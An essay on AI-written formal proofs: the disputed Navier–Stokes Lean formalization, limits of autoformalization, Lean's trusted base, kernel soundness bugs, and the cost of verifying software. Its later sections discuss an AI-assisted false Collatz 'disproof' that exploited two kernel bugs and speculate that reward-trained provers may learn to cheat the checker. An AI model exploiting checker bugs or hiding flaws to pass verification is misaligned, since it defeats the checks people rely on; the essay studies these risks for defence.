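One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that smoothness can break down, with both a written paper and a Lean formalization. GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to formalize the written proof, according to the announcement as quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

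OpenAI's code repository *NavierStokesAndEuler* describes two main theorems. The first states that, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. The second is a similar statement for flows that are periodic in space. These theorems correspond to two of the alternatives in the official problem description.

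People disagreed about whether OpenAI had proved the right theorem for the Navier-Stokes problem. The official description allows an outside force, and OpenAI's proof depends on one. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls this a controversial loophole, and Scientific American reported that many experts imagine the problem without the force. The Lean statement followed the official wording, so the disagreement was about that wording and not its translation into Lean.

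A second dispute is about the proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written paper with the Lean code and found that they differ in places. One example is a lemma about reversing a differential operator N. The lemma bounds the size of the result and its first m derivatives in terms of the input F and its derivatives.

```
Paper:  ‖N⁻¹F‖ (m derivatives) ≤ C · ‖F‖ (m + 4 derivatives)
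Lean:   ‖N⁻¹F‖ (m derivatives) ≤ K · ‖F‖ (m + 5 derivatives)
```

The Lean version requires control over one more derivative of F, so it is weaker than the paper's lemma and doesn't establish it. The difference comes from an infinite sum in the proof. In the paper, the terms of this sum shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency. The Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power, which is simpler to handle but requires the extra derivative.

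In the other example, a bound on how pressure contributes to the flow, both the result and the argument differ. The paper's bound uses only one measure of the velocity's size, while Lean's also uses a measure of how sharply the velocity changes. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare. When they pointed ChatGPT to these two passages and asked for discrepancies, it described each of them in a little over three minutes, but they warn that checking such differences by hand is very slow.

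A system that translates a written proof into Lean can produce a valid formal proof even when the written one is wrong. It starts with a fixed Lean statement, uses the written proof as a guide, and revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it. Nothing rewards it for following the written argument, and if that argument is wrong, it has to find another. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this by giving ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least zero whenever x is at least −1, and asking for a Lean version. The wrong proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

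Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written paper contains an error. They argue that the paper doesn't inherit Lean's guarantee, so it needs the same peer review as any other. That seems right to me, and it matters a lot to a mathematician who wants to understand the argument or reuse one of its lemmas, but much less to someone who only needs the final theorem to be true.

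### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also make a much stronger claim about the second task, that faithful autoformalization is harder than any computable problem. Their argument relies on a short, unusual passage of textbook prose.

Suppose an author numbers all polynomials with integer coefficients in n and at least nine further variables. For polynomial number e, the author defines n_e as the smallest natural number n for which the polynomial has no zeros when the other variables are natural numbers. The author then sets r_e = 1/(n_e + 1) and remarks that, obviously, (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1.

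The equation is school algebra, but the text assumes that n_e exists. For some polynomials, every n allows a zero, so n_e does not exist and the remark does not refer to anything. A faithful translator would have to recognize these cases and refuse to translate them.

No algorithm can always decide whether n_e exists. The theorem that settled Hilbert's tenth problem implies that polynomial equations can encode the behaviour of any computer program, so asking whether n_e exists amounts to asking whether a given program runs forever on some input. This is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a program stops on one given input and which Turing showed no algorithm can always answer. Even a device that could solve the halting problem would answer some of these cases wrongly or not at all. Bastounis and colleagues get still harder questions, without limit, by adding layers to the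 definition of n_e.

Trial and error with Lean doesn't help, because Lean's library often gives undefined expressions a default value. For example, `sInf` returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n has a zero for every n (x₁ = n, x₂ = 0), so n_e doesn't exist. A translation that uses `sInf` still sets n_e to 0 and r_e to 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

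The theorem is correct, but I don't think we can learn much from it about how often translators will go wrong in practice. It concerns a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or a refusal. It doesn't apply to a translator that may also answer "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues agree that any translator will have to leave some cases undecided. Mathematicians don't have a method for deciding whether an arbitrary n_e exists either. Programmers can still prove that particular programs halt, even though the halting problem is undecidable in general.

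Instead of `sInf`, a translator can use Lean's `Nat.find`, which requires a proof that a suitable number exists before it returns the smallest one. If the translator can't supply the proof, it leaves a `sorry` there. This might not count as a finished translation, but it makes the unproved assumption visible, and the kernel will check any proof supplied later.

The errors people have found include forgetting that zero is a natural number, formalizing a commented-out formula, and proving a corollary in place of the main theorem. None of the errors found has anything to do with undecidability, and a better translator or a careful reader could have caught them all. Of the concerns in this argument, I would worry most about default values, because they can make a formal statement mean something unintended without an exotic polynomial. In Mathlib, for example, 1 divided by 0 equals 0.

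The paper doesn't seem to have received a detailed reply yet. In a post about a month later, Buzzard asks a narrower question, whether the headline statement in the code matches the one in the paper. He notes that a human Lean expert can usually answer this easily.

### Checking a translation

One way to test a definition is to prove simple facts that ought to follow from it. For example, a one-line test catches a mistyped definition that makes every factorial equal 1.

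```lean
example : factorial 3 = 6 := by decide
```

This is false under the mistyped definition, and Lean rejects it. Assumptions need a different test, such as finding at least one case that satisfies them all. The theorem about primes equal to 4 would fail immediately, because no prime equals 4. Looking for a disproof, as AlphaProof does, exposes statements like the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem. These tests take little effort, and a model can write them, but they catch only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to test for.

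Back-translation is more systematic. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a language model formalize a statement, translate the result back into English, and then formalize that English again. They formalize it a second time because a program can check whether two formal statements are logically equivalent but can't do the same for English ones. If the two formal versions disagree, the method identifies which translation step failed and tries to repair it. They tested this on 150 traffic rules, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The version for the 2026 ICML conference, which they evaluated on the Texas Transportation Code and the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, doesn't need an answer key either.

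Agreement between the two versions is evidence of a good translation, but not proof. If the model misreads a rule at the start and then describes its misreading accurately, the two versions will still agree. Bastounis and colleagues object to back-translation on similar grounds, because someone still has to check that the resulting English is faithful to the formal text.

Some developers use a second AI as a reviewer. The workflow in *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) first drafts every statement with the proof left blank. A language model then compares each statement with its source and either approves it or sends it back for another draft. The prover starts only after approval, when the statements are locked, so it can't weaken a theorem that turns out to be difficult. Compilation alone is a poor measure of such drafts. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) point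 out in *Beyond Compilation* that the usual theorem-proving benchmarks never test translation, because they supply the formal statements.

AI reviewers can fail badly, as a Meta project showed in the spring of 2026. Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI models had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues recount what Lean users found when they read some of the output. Meta's paper had reported that 56 percent of the target statements in one book were formalized. A reader who went through that book found no statement without a fatal error and put the accurate share at 0 percent. Another reader found that in the algebraic geometry book the system had succeeded only on results already in Mathlib. These are individual readers' judgements of two of the 26 books,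 but differences in strictness can't explain a gap as large as the one between 56 and 0 percent.

So people still judge the other methods against human reading, though it isn't always clear what a reader should require of a translation. In a December 2025 discussion on Lean Zulip (2025), Timothy Chow agreed that mathematicians can formalize any theorem, but doubted whether a formalization captures everything they mean by it. Buzzard wasn't persuaded. Different formal systems build a group out of different parts, but theorems about groups don't depend on those parts. He compared the worry to complaining that a formalization leaves out how many letters the word "group" has. I find that convincing for most theorems. A translation needs to preserve what the theorem implies, which mathematicians usually agree on.

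Expert review of formal statements is more useful if it happens before any prover gets involved. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) describes two projects that take this approach. Formal Conjectures, run by Google DeepMind, collects formal statements of open problems. The Annals Challenge, based at Imperial College London, aims to state the theorems of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without proving them. Once people have checked a statement, any prover can work on it, and the kernel can check the resulting proof.

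## What a proof checker certifies and what must be trusted

When Lean accepts a proof of a correctly stated theorem, this establishes only that the formula follows from certain axioms by the rules of Lean's logic. The formula is guaranteed to be true only if the axioms are true and the rules never lead from true statements to a false one. The acceptance must also be genuine, which depends on the kernel's code, the compiler and runtime software that run it, the hardware, and an honest checking procedure. All of these belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to mean what it appears to mean.

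Lean certifies only the formula, whatever name its author gives it. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the equation p + q = n with, in effect, p + q − n = 0. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the formula for every even n from 6 upwards. For n = 20, it becomes 6 − 20 = 0, which is true in Lean. All six kernels on Comparator Live, a public proof-checking site, correctly accepted the proof, because the formula does follow from the axioms.

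### How strong Lean's logic is

Most mathematicians regard ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as the foundation of their subject. Lean uses a type theory instead. Every object has a type (3 is a natural number, for example), and Lean rejects expressions whose types don't fit together. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that both approaches began as answers to Bertrand Russell's 1901 paradox. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves would have to both be and not be a member of itself. The axioms of set theory rule out this set, and in type theory writing it down is a syntax error.

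In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, called a proof term. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement.

Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate ZFC into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into ZFC with extra axioms asserting that strongly inaccessible cardinals exist. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual ways of building bigger ones, such as taking all subsets of a set. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that they exist. An inaccessible cardinal yields a model in which all of ZFC's axioms hold, so ZFC would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

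Mario Carneiro, a Lean developer, showed that Lean's logic is equiconsistent with ZFC plus a list of axioms, one for each natural number n, stating that at least n inaccessible cardinals exist. Equiconsistent means that if either system contains a contradiction, so does the other. Set theorists have worked with inaccessible cardinals since the 1930s without finding a contradiction.

But equiconsistency is a weak guarantee. Peano arithmetic is equiconsistent even with the version that adds the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves the stronger result that Lean's logic and the extended version of ZFC prove exactly the same formulas of second-order arithmetic, the language for statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers.

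This large class of formulas includes Fermat's Last Theorem and the claim that a given program never stops. It also includes a good deal of analysis, since a set of natural numbers can encode a real number. Anyone who trusts the extended set theory about such statements has no further reason to doubt Lean's logic about them. They could still doubt that the kernel, the program meant to implement that logic, does so correctly.

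### Axioms, placeholders and compiled code

A user can see which axioms a Lean proof relies on by typing `#print axioms` and the theorem's name. Ordinary proofs use at most three axioms. `propext` states that two statements are equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty type, and Lean derives from it the rule that every statement is either true or false. `Quot.sound` allows related objects to be treated as the same, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as one fraction.

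This report is necessary because Lean's editor puts blue ticks next to a theorem even when its proof depends on another theorem that nobody has proved.

```lean
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry
theorem four_eq_five : 4 = 5 := helper

#print axioms four_eq_five
-- 'four_eq_five' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

`four_eq_five` gets the ticks because its proof is complete if `helper` is true. But the axiom report lists `sorryAx`, the axiom Lean uses for every placeholder proof. An unfamiliar name in the report usually means the author has added an axiom, and the theorem can then be trusted only as far as that axiom can. If one of AlphaProof's private placeholder axioms remained in a finished proof, the report would list it too.

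Lean can also prove some statements by calculation. The one-line test that `factorial 3 = 6` uses the command `decide`, which evaluates the claim by Lean's logical rules. This can be too slow for large calculations. The faster `native_decide` compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and adds the answer as an axiom. The trusted base then also includes Lean's compiler and any faster code that programmers have supplied to replace library functions. Independent checkers can't verify such a proof, because they have no access to the compiler.

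*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Ilunga's employer, the security company Trail of Bits, found a fault in Lean while experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. In one extreme case, its logical definition gives an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole original. It was therefore possible to prove by ordinary evaluation that the result was empty and by compiled evaluation that it wasn't. Anything can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

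Lean's editor showed blue ticks next to this proof, but the axiom report revealed the problem, which was not in the kernel. Besides the three usual axioms, the report listed a fourth with `native_decide` in its name, which came from the compiled code. Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom of this kind for each compiled calculation, so a reader can count the compiled calculations in a proof. Lean's developers finished fixing the fault five days after Trail of Bits reported it.

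### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

An axiom report is usually enough if the proof's author is honest. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

Lean proofs call for caution because a Lean file is a program. Its tactics can run any code while Lean builds the proof, and it can redefine Lean's notation, so a line that looks like an ordinary theorem may mean something else. A hostile file could take over the user's computer, and then no check run on that computer, including the axiom report, would provide much assurance.

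One precaution is `lean4checker`, which rechecks the proofs Lean has stored on disk by running them through the kernel again. This catches code that adds a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. But it assumes that the stored files have a valid format, and the user has to run the author's code to produce them.

The Lean Language Reference recommends a stricter tool, `comparator`, for any proof that might be malicious. The user writes a trusted challenge file, which for `factorial_pos` would contain the definition of factorial and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The prover supplies a separate solution file. A settings file names the theorem and the axioms the proof may use. The one here is adapted from the example on Reservoir, Lean's package index.

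```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["factorial_pos"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

Comparator builds the solution inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to protect the rest of the computer from hostile code. It then exports the proof terms as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the data has a valid format, that the theorem matches the one in the challenge file, and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms. Finally, it runs the proof through Lean's kernel and, because of the last setting, through nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

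Even then, the user has to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator and its sandbox work, that no invalid proof can get past all the kernels, and that the challenge file states the right theorem. Compilers and hardware also matter, since either could make a correct kernel give a wrong answer. A random hardware error is unlikely to recur on another machine, so repeating the check there protects well against it. A compiler bug would recur there, but it probably wouldn't affect a kernel written in another language.

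Lecture notes from MIT (2026) describe proof checking in cryptographic terms, where a prover supplies a certificate and a verifier checks it. The comparison fits comparator well because cryptographers generally assume that the prover may be cheating, whereas mathematicians who use proof assistants have mostly worried about honest mistakes.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 a false proof got past both Lean's kernel and an independent one. The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception.

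On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel had skipped a check on a complicated kind of data-type definition, so it could accept a contradiction. Lean's front end, which translates what users type, did make the check, but a proof's author can bypass the front end.

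Nanoda also made the check, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed about a week before anyone reported Lean's. The disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, has suggested another explanation, that AI models had recently become good enough to find such bugs.

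On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. The release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference, acknowledge that the bug worked even against comparator and advise anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

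A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had adapted that part of the code from the kernel. An additional kernel therefore adds much less protection if its code comes from the first. Kernels also have to be up to date. The corrected nanoda would have rejected Kumar's disproof, but someone using a copy from a week earlier would have seen two kernels accept a false theorem.

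The developers then looked for more bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped them with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity, which found other programming mistakes in Lean's kernel. De Moura lists six fixes, and nanoda caught all of these errors. A second postmortem followed on August 24. That year, people using Claude also found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel.

By October the developers had made checking with several kernels much easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced a command, `lake check`, that exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox. With `--paranoid`, it runs four additional kernels, including nanoda and two with formal proofs about their own code, and a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.

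The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site, tests kernels on a collection of proofs that they should accept or reject. In May 2026 the collection had 140 valid and 97 invalid examples, not counting the largest files. The developers have since added Kumar's exploit to the tests.

### Paulson's criticism and de Moura's reply

Two days after the fix, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that the bug reflected a mistake in Lean's design. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but thinks that Lean's kernel does too much and that storing proofs so that other programs can recheck them has been of little use.

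Isabelle relies on an idea Robin Milner developed about half a century ago. He designed a programming language in which a programmer can define a type whose objects only certain functions can create. In a proof assistant, "theorem" is such a type, and the functions are the rules of logic. Other code can apply the rules in any order, but it cannot create a theorem any other way. The system doesn't need to keep the proof, because the theorem's existence shows that the rules produced it.

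Lean keeps the proof terms, which can take up a lot of memory. Their main advantage is that an independent program can check them. Paulson compares keeping them for this purpose to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown. He knew of no case in which such a program had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and nanoda, one of these programs, had accepted the invalid Collatz disproof, as Lean's kernel had.

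The objection to Lean's large kernel concerns data types such as the natural numbers, whose definition lists the ways to build their members. Every natural number is either 0 or one more than another natural number. Lean's kernel has complicated built-in rules for such types. Isabelle's developers instead construct the types from a few basic principles, outside the kernel. Paulson describes this difference with Russell's remark that postulating what one wants has the advantages of "theft over honest toil". The construction takes much more work, but a mistake in it can't lead to a contradiction, because the kernel still checks each step.

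De Moura's account of the bug, which appeared two days later, doesn't mention Paulson but bears on both criticisms. De Moura argues that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the disproof needed two different bugs in two programs. The six later fixes support this more directly, because in each case nanoda caught an error that Lean's kernel had missed, which Paulson had never seen happen. However, those errors came from a deliberate search, and nanoda has not yet exposed a false theorem that people believed.

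De Moura also rejects a proposal to restrict the code that Lean users can run while building a proof, because an attacker could still write Lean's stored files directly or change the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad proofs by itself, in a separate process. The same argument applies to Milner's design, where restricting which code can create a theorem protects well against mistakes in other code but might not stop hostile code that can alter the memory of the program it runs in. Sending the proof to a separate checker protects against this, but the system must have a proof to send.

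Paulson's point about the size of the kernel holds up better. De Moura stresses that the July bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. But complicated rules are harder to program correctly, and the missing check was in one of the most complicated parts of the kernel. Breitner, who thinks people exaggerated their doubts about the theory behind that part, agrees that its bookkeeping made bugs more likely.

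Lean's developers have since done some of this work. In August, Breitner announced a tool that rebuilds any Lean data type from five basic ones, along with proofs that the rebuilt version obeys the expected rules. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a wider effort to simplify Lean's logic so that checkers are easier to write. The Arena now has 36 checkers.

### Whether AI agents will cheat the checker

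Since training rewards a prover for any proof that Lean accepts, a model might learn to look for kernel bugs. Breitner calls this worry theoretical so far. In December 2026 he wrote that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky.

This is one expert's experience, and a developer might not hear about a successful exploit during a company's private training runs. Still, it makes the Collatz episode weak evidence about what models do on their own. The episode shows more clearly that a person with an AI model can now find and combine flaws in two kernels.

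*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but is wrong, and experienced Lean programmers who examine it take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw could be a bug or a misleading theorem statement. Max expects to win because reinforcement learning often produces models that cheat, and companies have strong reasons to train on Lean.

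Thomas also expects models to cheat, but thinks people will catch them faster. Exported proofs contain no code that can run, so programmers can safely take them apart and examine them in many ways. An exploit that gets past a kernel often looks wrong when examined another way. For example, Lean rejects the bad definition from the Collatz disproof when it is written as ordinary Lean code. Max acknowledges that everyone who reviewed that disproof, including Claude, noticed the cheating. Thomas worries more about small exploits hidden in enormous proofs, and models can now write millions of lines.

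The early argument for proof-based AI was that an agent takes the risk of a false axiom only once, however many times it rewrites itself. The same is true of a kernel bug, but the size of that risk depends on who writes the proofs. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the July bug, so it could have stayed in the kernel for years without affecting an honest proof. If an agent's prover is looking for a way past the kernel, the agent can't assume that such a bug will stay harmless.

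## What it costs to prove software correct

Before language models could write proofs, proving software correct took specialists years. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory and decides what each program may do). In 2009 an Australian team finished a proof in Isabelle that seL4's C code always follows a formal description of how the kernel should behave.

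Proving the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, according to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025). That comes to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of C.

Some of that effort went into tools that later projects could reuse. Heiser (2009), one of the project's researchers, counted 12 person-years for the kernel proof and 10 for general frameworks, and estimated that a repeat would take 6. Building a similar kernel by ordinary methods, without a proof, would take 4 to 6. Testing had found 16 bugs, and verification found 160 more in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification.

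seL4 was cheap compared with other very reliable software. Heiser put the cost of verification at $6 million. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at a high security level, which comes to $8.7 million for a kernel of this size. It says certification would give less assurance than the proof. But most software doesn't need certification. Kleppmann argues that for most systems the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of proving them absent, partly because users rather than developers bear the cost of the bugs. Kleppmann's "wild guess" was that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs.

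Formalizing mathematics took similar effort. An older rule of thumb was that one textbook page takes about 40 hours to formalize. At that rate, the roughly 15,000 pages of the classification of finite simple groups would take 600,000 hours, or about 300 working years, whereas Axiom's agents took 24 days.

*Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post by a member of the seL4 team on the blog microkerneldude, proposed lowering the cost of verification by writing fewer lines of proof per line of code and by generating proofs automatically. Language models can now generate proofs automatically, but these proofs are much longer than the older ones, often by a factor of ten or more.

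### Turning a test into a theorem

The largest project so far began with tests that programmers had already written. Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, runs a program on huge numbers of random or mutated inputs to see whether any crash it. Each fuzz test is a short function, the entry point, that takes arbitrary bytes and passes them to the library under test. A simplified test for cJSON, a small C library that reads JSON data, looks like this.

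```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    cJSON *json = cJSON_ParseWithLength((const char *)data, size);
    cJSON_Delete(json);
    return 0;
}
```

The function calls cJSON to parse the bytes as JSON, frees the memory and returns. It contains no expected answer. The programmer only expects that nothing goes wrong, whatever the bytes are.

A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ different inputs of just 100 bytes. But the programmer's expectation is already a general claim, and it is easy to write as a theorem. In outline:

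```
For every input smaller than 64 MB,
if the machine model runs the compiled test on that input,
the program exits normally.
```

A crash, a memory-safety error (such as reading outside the memory the program owns) or a failed assertion would make this false. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if some condition doesn't hold.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, in work by Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company. The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project for open-source software. The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, and the work took a few weeks. Anthropic reports that the token cost fell from one Claude model to the next.

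The proofs cover every input by induction, just as the proof of `factorial_pos` covers every number. Suppose a library skips spaces at the start of its input with this line of C, where `i` is the current position and `n` is the length of the input.

```c
while (i < n && data[i] == ' ') i++;
```

The prover looks for an invariant, a fact that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every iteration. Here the invariant is `i ≤ n`. It holds at the start because `i` is 0. The program reads `data[i]` only if `i < n`, so the read stays inside the input, and adding 1 to `i` then leaves it no larger than `n`. The same argument applies however many times the loop runs.

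If the programmer had typed `i <= n` instead, the program would read one byte too far on an input containing only spaces. The proof would get stuck there, because the prover couldn't show that the read was safe. Trying to prove code correct therefore also finds bugs. Anthropic says that Claude found and patched some that had gone unnoticed for years. In those cases, the theorem is about the patched library and doesn't apply to older copies that people still use.

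### Why the proofs are about compiled code

Computers don't run C. A compiler first translates it into machine instructions, and the Anthropic proofs are about those instructions, for a processor design called RISC-V. The loop above might become:

```
loop: bgeu a1, a2, done    # stop if position >= length
      add  t0, a0, a1      # address of the next byte
      lbu  t1, 0(t0)       # read that byte
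      bne  t1, t2, done    # stop if it is not a space
      addi a1, a1, 1       # position + 1
      j    loop
```

Compiled code is longer and harder to read than source code. The variable names are gone, and the prover has to work out what each register (a slot for a number inside the processor) contains at every step. The advantage is a smaller trusted base. The seL4 team had to assume that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. A proof about the compiled program still depends on a model of the hardware, but a compiler bug can't undermine it, because the theorem is about the compiler's output.

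*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives two more reasons. A complete model of a processor's instructions is smaller than a complete model of a programming language, and the same method works for programs in any language. Leip's team proved the behaviour of a whole Linux program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. They note that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. A RISC-V proof doesn't directly cover the x86 version of the same library, although many bugs in the C code would appear in both.

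Working at this level makes proofs very long. For cJSON, 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of Rocq. That is roughly 1,600 lines of proof per line of code, about 70 times the ratio for seL4. Some of that length probably comes from reasoning about single instructions and about the standard library code inside the compiled program. Claude's proofs also had little need to be short, since no person had to read them. At the seL4 team's pace of about 10,000 lines a year per person, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. That figure doesn't measure the labour Claude saved, because no human team would have written proofs like these.

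### What the theorems leave out

The no-crash theorems are narrower than the seL4 theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the main conditions. Inputs must be under 64 MB. The model treats each program as single-threaded, so the theorems don't cover bugs that appear only when several threads run at once. The model also includes a description of Linux's behavior and a fixed memory budget, and a real machine might differ from either. Functions that no fuzz test reaches could still contain any kind of bug.

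Even under these conditions, the theorem doesn't establish that a library does what its users want. cJSON could read every number in a file as 0 and still satisfy the theorem for the test above. A test with a stronger assertion gives a stronger theorem. For example, if a test compresses some data, decompresses the result and fails unless the output matches the original, then proving that the test never fails proves that decompression always recovers the original data.

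The developer of lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, proved directly that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for data under 1 GB. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break the library with a Claude agent and several standard bug-finding tools. More than 105 million runs found no memory vulnerabilities in the verified code. But the developer's theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, so it doesn't establish what happens when someone opens a corrupted file.

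The 239 entry points are the ones where Claude succeeded. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the targets it couldn't prove, the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, and the trusted components that weren't already public. It has invited others to check the work. All the proofs depend on Rocq's kernel, which has had bugs.

### Other measurements

The closest comparison with seL4 is a proof about xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), two MIT researchers verified its kernel, 6,657 lines of C and assembly, with Claude Code writing the proofs. Zeldovich also co-wrote the Anthropic study, so the two aren't wholly independent. The project took 102 days from idea to finished theorem, including building a new framework for reasoning about the hardware. If both researchers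 worked every day, that is about 0.03 person-days per line, a sixteenth of the figure for seL4.

The correctness proof for the xv6 kernel has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 for each line of source code. It covers the compiled kernel running on eight processor cores, including interrupts, disk access and power failures. Work on the proof uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, which was not designed for verification, and two more in the official RISC-V model and its translation into Lean.

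Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't have to read the proofs, but they still did a lot of the work. They planned the framework in detail, helped design the intermediate specifications, and wrote the agents instructions totaling about three times the length of their long paper.

Their main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem doesn't require any output, so a kernel that froze would satisfy it. The researchers ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it responds. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program's secrets leaking to another.

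In November 2026, Google DeepMind addressed secrecy in the encryption software behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of agent. One kind writes Lean specifications under human guidance, and the other searches for proofs without help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof about code for ARM processors. The properties they proved include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.

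The people on the project had to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. That is about 1/250 the length of the proof but three times the length of seL4's C code, though other projects could reuse the processor description. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library.

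Counts of proof lines are rough. DeepMind's own announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), reports over three million lines, less than half the number in the paper. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) credits Claude with a billion lines in the Anthropic project, more than five times the 180 million above. The totals may include different material, such as generated files or abandoned attempts.

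Smaller projects give a better idea of the labour saved, because some of their developers estimated how long the same job would take with or without AI. A June presentation from Lean (2026) reports a formalization of the borrow checker for Move, a programming language for blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data in memory. With Claude, the work took 27 working days and 39,000 lines, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. Category Labs, a blockchain developer, spent four person-weeks on a Rocq proof by hand in July 2025. In *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, it expects that the same proof would now take less than one person-week.

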